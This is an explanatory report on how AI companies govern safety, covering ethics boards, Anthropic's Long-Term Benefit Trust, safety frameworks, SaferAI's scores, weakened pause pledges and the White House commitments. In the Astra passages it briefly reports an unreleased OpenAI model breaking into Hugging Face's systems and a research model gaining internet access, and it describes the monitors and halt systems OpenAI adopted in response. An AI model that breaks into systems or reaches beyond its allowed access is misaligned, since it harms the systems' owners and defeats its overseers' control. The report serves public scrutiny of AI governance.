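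### Google's two boards

Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind reportedly included an ethics board, but neither company disclosed who sat on it. The board may have had real influence, but outsiders could not tell, so its existence should hardly have changed their view of either company.

DeepMind later formed an Institutional Review Committee, an internal group that oversees its human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues, relying on DeepMind's own account, wrote that the committee had played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

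Google was much more open about its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on March 26, 2019. It named all eight members, who were to meet four times a year, unpaid, and give Google's engineers nonbinding advice. One of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon said on Twitter that he would not take part. Google employees petitioned for the removal of another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

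Critics often cite the council as the clearest example of ethics washing, and its lack of power over any project supports their view. But it closed before it could give any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened. Schuett and colleagues concluded more narrowly that a poor choice of first members can destroy a board. The episode also suggests that Google's employees, who had no formal role in the matter, had more influence over the company than the council would have.

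### Axon's board, followed in 2019 and bypassed in 2022

Axon's board could only give advice, but the company followed it on an important product. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify using it on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose for the time being. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, drafted the board's reports and provided its staff, so members didn't have to rely on Axon employees for this work.

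Axon probably found the advice easy to accept, because it wasn't yet selling the product and San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition a month earlier. Still, a company that wanted a board only for appearances would not have let it publish a report against a technology its customers might buy.

In June 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. It had not consulted its ethics board. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the board's eleven members resigned. According to those who resigned, a majority of the board had voted only weeks earlier against even a narrow trial of such drones by police. Axon paused the project within days of the announcement.

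The members stopped the drones, at least for a while, but only by resigning, which a board can do only once. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon had followed the old board's advice against this for six years, half of them after the board was gone.

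### OpenAI's directors and its safety committee

OpenAI's board had far more formal power in 2023 than any advisory board. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

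An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company's value depended on staff and investors who could go elsewhere. A board that halted a profitable release over safety concerns might meet the same resistance.

The directors had also been short of information. Helen Toner, who left the board after Altman's return and co-wrote the CSET report on costly signals, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board could not have reviewed the release in advance.

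OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, then made it independent and removed him that September. In October 2025, an agreement with California's attorney general gave the committee explicit power to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The agreement is stronger than a company policy because OpenAI can't rewrite it on its own. But Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of a stock-market listing.

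The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of the commercial company and appoints all of its directors. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, as does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

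In ordinary cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee has no part in that decision unless it notices a problem and intervenes. Aprill also pointed out that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed, so outsiders could hardly tell a committee that had never objected to anything from one that had quietly forced several delays.

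### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of other people its conduct affects, and its broad stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that, according to experts, the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

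The Long-Term Benefit Trust lets people outside the company help choose those directors. Anthropic describes it as a body of five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company's outside lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board (four of seven directors).

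The Trust had the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but its choices did not always make up a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted that one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May 2026. The Trust could still fill the seat but had not done so by early October, so directors it had chosen held three of the six occupied seats. If they had opposed the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie in most cases.

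The Trust has little direct control over models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic, in its filing, explicitly denied the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reported that, under the company's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment, and the plan to release a model based on it, are adequate. The Trust and the board must both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

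That exception is important because a company in a race will often be tempted to argue that somebody else would release the same thing anyway. The exception leaves most other releases to management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can stop the company's decisions. To stop an ordinary release, the Trust would have to act through the directors it appoints. According to loops, the Trust receives advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give those directors time to object.

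The people who could overrule the Trust have changed over time. An older version of the company's charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, let holders of 85% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares, change the Trust's terms. As late as June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Since the listing, a company owned by the seven founders has held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is well protected from shareholders who want faster profits, but less protected from the founders, whose decisions it might one day need to oppose.

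Outside shareholders would find it hard to defend the Trust in court. Sharma reports that investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the case. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so such a stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars or more. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

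Much therefore depends on the trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah praising the new trustee's background in law, governance and international affairs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October 2026. Mowshowitz judged that the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

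KSL identified the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows a lot about judging whether a risky product is ready for sale. But neither man has made a career of testing AI models, so the committee has to rely on the company's staff or outside specialists to tell it when an assessment is wrong.

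Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of the structure will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The Trust's best-known decisions so far have been appointments, which don't show what its directors would do about a dangerous model that was about to earn billions of dollars.

### Ethics and safety teams inside companies

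Employees can see far more than trustees or advisers, and they can raise a problem while engineers are still designing a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers described companies whose policies, practices and results did not match, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

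Three features of the companies got in the ethics workers' way. Product teams worked towards launch dates, which ethical objections threatened. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and the workers struggled to quantify the harms they prevented. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships their influence depended on, so someone who had spent months persuading one manager might have to start again with another. The workers had to rely on persuasion, and those who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Interviews can't show how common these conditions are, but they explain how a company can employ sincere and capable ethics staff whose work changes very little.

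Companies can also close a team at any time. In March 2023 Schiffer and Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, but cut the team that had helped designers apply them. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members to its generative AI group.

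OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, but OpenAI didn't give it all the computing power it had promised. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, the company also disbanded a group that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for more advanced AI.

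By the 2025 test, a team was never central if the company can close it without disturbing product launches. That inference is reasonable for Microsoft's team, which had already lost most of its staff, but less certain when a company moves people into product groups, as Meta did, because outsiders can see only that the separate team has gone. An ethics specialist who works alongside engineers every day may well have more influence than one in a separate department, though that specialist also reports to a manager with a launch date to meet.

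### Whether boards are decoration

Critics who call ethics boards decoration can point to Google's council, Axon's decision to bypass its board over drones, and the four days in which OpenAI's directors lost control of the company. Defenders can point to Axon's face recognition decision and to Microsoft's Aether Committee, an internal advisory group. Eric Horvitz, one of the committee's leaders, said in 2018 that Microsoft had cut off significant sales because of its recommendations. Lost sales would be better evidence than Axon's face recognition decision, since they cost the company money immediately, but Horvitz did not name the customers and nobody outside Microsoft could check his claim.

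These examples show that a board without a veto can change a decision. An adviser can bring up a danger that the company had missed, or strengthen the position of employees who already wanted to delay. Schuett and colleagues regard a board as an additional layer of defence that is useful in high-stakes work even when it partly duplicates what others do. They also point out that a board could make things worse if other teams expect it to catch mistakes and so assess risks less thoroughly. A part-time board that only glances at a risk assessment is most likely to have this effect, because its approval looks like a second check even though nobody has done one.

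The stronger version of the critics' argument is that companies take advice only when they have little to lose by it. Axon's history fits this fairly well, but one company's history can't establish it. The critics would need cases in which a board gave unwelcome advice about a valuable product, and both sides would need to know what happened next.

Journalists write about ethics boards that collapse and members who resign, but hardly ever about a committee that persuaded an engineer to change a product. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of governance practices, mentions ethics committees at Adobe and Sony, both of which have had far less attention than Google's council received in nine days. These committees would make little news whether they were effective or useless. Companies also bias the record by publicising the times a committee helped. Counting the famous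 cases therefore can't show how often ethics boards succeed.

A company could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many proposals its board reviewed, how many it changed or rejected, and how often management overrode it.

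## What safety frameworks commit a company to do

An ethics board considers a model when someone presents it, while a company with a safety framework tries to decide in advance what it will do about a dangerous model, because caution is harder once the product is finished and has a launch date. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

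### How a framework should work

Most frameworks follow the same five steps. The company names a risk, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could make that harm much more likely. It tests its models for that ability. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must have specified safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or defences against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops training or releasing the model until they are.

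Companies base thresholds on what a model can do, not on harm it has already done, because some harms could be irreversible. Testers therefore have to find a dangerous ability before criminals do, and they may miss it if they don't try hard enough. Companies also need a margin for error, since a model may improve between tests. A mistake at one step can defeat the rest. For example, a company that sets its threshold too high can run every test, follow its policy exactly and still release a dangerous model.

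### One threshold from test to decision

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows the steps in practice. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

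On August 7, OpenAI decided from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached this level, and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, along with many jobs involving Astra that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. After more tests, it announced on September 1 that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold and how much to a recent incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

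Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile the test results into one report and the planned safeguards into another. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The leaders then decide, and may accept the remaining risk. They may also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

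OpenAI's leaders still had much to decide when Astra arrived. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, found that OpenAI had detailed the security it required for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at the Critical level if it lacked adequate safeguards. It defined many of its new security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when it already had the model. An outsider reading the framework a year earlier could have predicted that OpenAI would respond in some way at this threshold, but not what it would do.

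### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Its researchers used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if the company didn't mention the matter, to 100%. They published all 780 scores, each with quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

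| Company | Governance | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
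| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best of every peer combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The bottom row shows the scores of a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve companies on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that others already have. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can follow banks in using risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis, the hypothetical company scores only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

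The companies lost many points for discretionary wording. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. A company can keep a promise of this kind by doing nothing, so a careless developer can make it as easily as a careful one. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead, but none scored above 50% for its commitment to halt when safeguards fall short.

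None of the twelve companies properly defined its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept, and all scored below 25% on this criterion. SaferAI's ideal is a stated probability and severity, for instance less than a 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the probability or the severity. None of the companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Without such figures, people can disagree in good faith about whether the same test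 results show that a company has kept its commitments.

Internal audit was mostly missing from the twelve companies' frameworks. Internal auditors are employees who test whether the company's controls work and who are independent of the managers they check. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on this, and Microsoft scored highest with 50%. Promises of outside review were more common. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual review of whether it had followed its procedures, though not of whether they worked. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic has since done so, but only for reviews of its risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the external reviewers to publish anything, including concerns about the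 company's conduct, except confidential information.

The companies also prepared mainly for known dangers. Nine scored 0% for commitments to look for new kinds of risk. Some researchers consider losing control of a model the gravest danger, but the median score for measures against it was 6%. The companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could score well by making detailed promises it ignored, or badly because it hadn't published its excellent procedures. The scores also reflect whether a company describes a process rather than how good the process is, so a company gets credit for naming an outside auditor even if the auditor is incompetent.

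The benchmark is deliberately aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and Anthropic's 34% does not mean it failed a standard that others have met. The comparison between companies is more useful than the percentages, although even the ranking depends on the choice of criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but two other ratings that assess more than frameworks put Google DeepMind ahead.

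SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can check the scores. But people who help draft a document tend to include what they look for, so an independent scorer would have been better for G42. G42 may also have found strong promises easier to make than OpenAI did, because a company with less capable models is less likely to have to act on them. Sixteen of the 65 best scores went to developers other than the five that SaferAI considered to be at the frontier.

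### The pause pledges before and after

A framework matters most when it would require a company to stop. In July 2026, a panel of seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios noted that the institute has long favoured aggressive action against AI risk and that prominent panel members share its concerns. Readers can check the panel's finding by comparing the companies' old and new commitments.

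| Company | Earlier pledge | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if its models outgrow its safeguards | 2026: delay a very capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals can make a strong case for safety |
| OpenAI | 2023: release nothing above "medium risk" | 2025: release High models with safeguards, which may change if a rival releases a similar model without them |
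| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready at a threshold | 2025: may justify a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors' models |
| Meta | 2025: stop development if safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat | 2026: weaker or gone, according to the institute's panel |

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its pledge had been the best known. PC Gamer quoted the original, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that the pledge always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it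 could lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

Before version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and allowed itself to weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from the safeguards it already has and promises stronger ones mainly if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that version 3 did not lower any existing protection. But security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, once a requirement for more dangerous models, is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

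The two remaining promises to delay apply only to a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or help to double the pace of AI progress. They also require strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. In that case, Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning and, if that reasoning relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, to get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but does not commit to it.

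OpenAI's old and new rules are more similar than they look, because the old "medium" limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The new rule, however, also depends on what rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, and that safety experts were split over the revision. OpenAI insisted it would make any such change cautiously, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI also dropped a workstream for finding new categories of risk.

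Already in 2025, a competitor's release could remove Meta's duty to stop under its pledge, because a model can't "uniquely enable" an attack if another company's model would do as well. Axios didn't report how Meta had changed the pledge since.

### New knowledge, competition and goalposts

Companies give two main reasons for these revisions. One is that they have learned from experience. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months and tried to keep a sixfold margin in computing power between the tested model and a dangerous one. In 2024 it moved to testing every six months, because teams had been rushing tests that they could have improved, and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could predict abilities that precisely. These explanations are plausible, and some later revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust power to demand an external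 review of a risk report. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise presents that year's revision as an improvement, with a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards.

The other reason is that stopping alone may be futile. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before it had to choose whether to keep it. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

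Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, added an argument that doesn't depend on rivals. In a passage Gallagher quotes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky didn't think the company had given in to this pressure. But a threshold that triggers an expensive stop still gives the people who run the tests a reason not to find dangerous abilities.

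Anthropic came close to crossing one such threshold. On February 10, 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy removed the threshold and the obligation. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic dropped the obligation just as it came close to applying. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its stronger models, so it did not use the change to avoid discussing the risk.

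Researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate long delays. Gallagher treats Anthropic's revision as confirming their prediction. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund, who had never thought a pause likely, were also dismayed at first, but came to prefer an honest revision to a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

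Competition can explain why a company won't promise to stop alone, but it doesn't explain every weakened commitment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases its most capable models, neither of which would be much of a burden. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also changed a threshold from AI doubling the speed of AI progress to AI "substantially accelerating" it. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. They made the companies' conduct harder to check, and keeping the original commitments would not have made either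 company fall behind its competitors.

Clauses that depend on what competitors do also interact. Suppose each of three developers allows itself to be slightly less careful than its least careful rival. If one cuts a safeguard, the second can follow, and the first may then cut another. Every step complies with all three policies, since none sets a minimum standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds would penalise a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points about incentives are right, which is why Anthropic itself says that regulators or other third parties should ultimately judge all developers' safety arguments.

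### OpenAI's rules after Astra

A company with separate legal and voluntary safety frameworks can make its most impressive promises in the one that the law doesn't enforce. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Its existing main framework, the Preparedness Framework, remains the basis for practices that go further (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic had made the same division a few months earlier. Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its levels of risk.

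*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputed. By August 18, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had already introduced stricter rules for training, with automated monitors watching training and tests that involved tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched. A developer that wanted only a respectable document would have had little reason to accept such a large expense.

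In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI and called them an "aspirational north star".

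By then OpenAI had another reason to tighten its rules, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

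Safety cases reverse the burden of proof. Under a threshold, a developer can continue unless a test finds something alarming, but under a safety case it must stop unless somebody can argue that continuing is safe. This suits a field in which tests may miss things. But a company that judges its own argument can nearly always pass, and outsiders will find it harder to tell that it has accepted a weak argument than that it has ignored a numerical threshold. Anthropic has moved in the same direction, from fixed lists of safeguards to "strong arguments" and regular risk reports. The value of both companies' frameworks therefore increasingly depends on who is allowed to read the argument and reject it.

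### What a promise its author can revise tells an observer

Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy is fairly typical of a voluntary commitment, though more open than most. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, though it doesn't need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish the new version and record the differences, but may do so on the day the change takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

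A revisable pledge is still more credible than empty talk, because outsiders can see the company change it and hold the change against it. The company should keep the pledge as long as doing so costs less than revising it. Suppose that holding back a model costs $100 million a week, and that openly withdrawing the pledge would cost $300 million in lost customers, recruits and goodwill. The pledge then gives the company a reason to wait for up to three weeks. A company that would wait longer does so because it cares about the danger, and would probably have waited without a pledge. An observer can therefore rely on a revisable framework for modest sacrifices, such as paying for tests or delaying a release by days, but not for the long and expensive stop that the early pledges seemed to offer.

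Revising a pledge also does a company less damage as more companies do it. Anthropic was criticized for weeks after dropping its pledge, but the next company to drop one can point to Anthropic as a precedent, as Williams and Freund feared. Dropping a pledge may also hurt careful developers more than careless ones, since more of their employees joined because of it. If so, a pledge is somewhat better evidence that a company is careful than its wording suggests, at least until the company withdraws it.

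Observers can learn more from the revisions than from any single version. If a company explains a change and makes it long before a model nears the threshold, it has probably learned something. It probably has another motive if it quietly replaces "will" with "may" shortly before a release. Reading the versions in order also keeps observers from the common mistake of crediting a company for a policy it no longer has. SaferAI gave its top score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had replaced by the time the study appeared.

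A company could make its promise more credible by giving several months' notice before weakening it, or by letting someone outside the company veto the change. OpenAI has accepted something close to a veto once, in its agreement with California's attorney general on the powers of its safety committee. It can't change that agreement alone, although it can rewrite the thresholds that the committee enforces.

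## Whether companies keep their published commitments

A company may leave its commitments unchanged and still not keep them. The largest study of whether AI companies keep their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores all 16 companies that made commitments to the US government in 2023, based on what each had published about its own conduct by the end of 2024.

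### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Each made the same eight commitments. Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. One indicator was whether the company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the remaining scores until it reached a decision.

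The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score | Behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Eight companies got full marks without making such models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
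| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that their trust and safety teams had real power |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only two showed that they shared private information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two tested for every risk on the White House's list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
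| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The 17% average comes from the study's summary. The average in its detailed results is 23%, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has full marks there but a zero in the summary. In both versions, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no adequate evidence that they were protecting their weights as promised.

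### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero whenever they couldn't find adequate evidence in its own publications, and they ignored leaks and news reports, so a zero doesn't show that the company broke its commitment. A company with excellent security may not want to publish details that could help thieves. But it can usually disclose something about its security, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators on model weights.

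Some promises also hardly applied to the companies that made them. Meta scored zero for protecting model weights, but it released the weights of its main models publicly. Other signatories largely didn't develop models. The companies that signed in September 2023 had limited their commitments to future models more powerful than the best they already had, so the commitments may never have applied to a company that didn't build one.

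Missing information is stronger evidence of a broken commitment when the company had promised to publish it. Of the eight commitments, only public reporting required publication, and 11 companies got no point for reporting safety evaluations. Those 11 probably broke the commitment, unless they had released nothing that it covered.

The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. As with SaferAI's scores, a company could also earn points for a programme it described but didn't run.

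The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that didn't sign. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 four months before it signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' business practices better.

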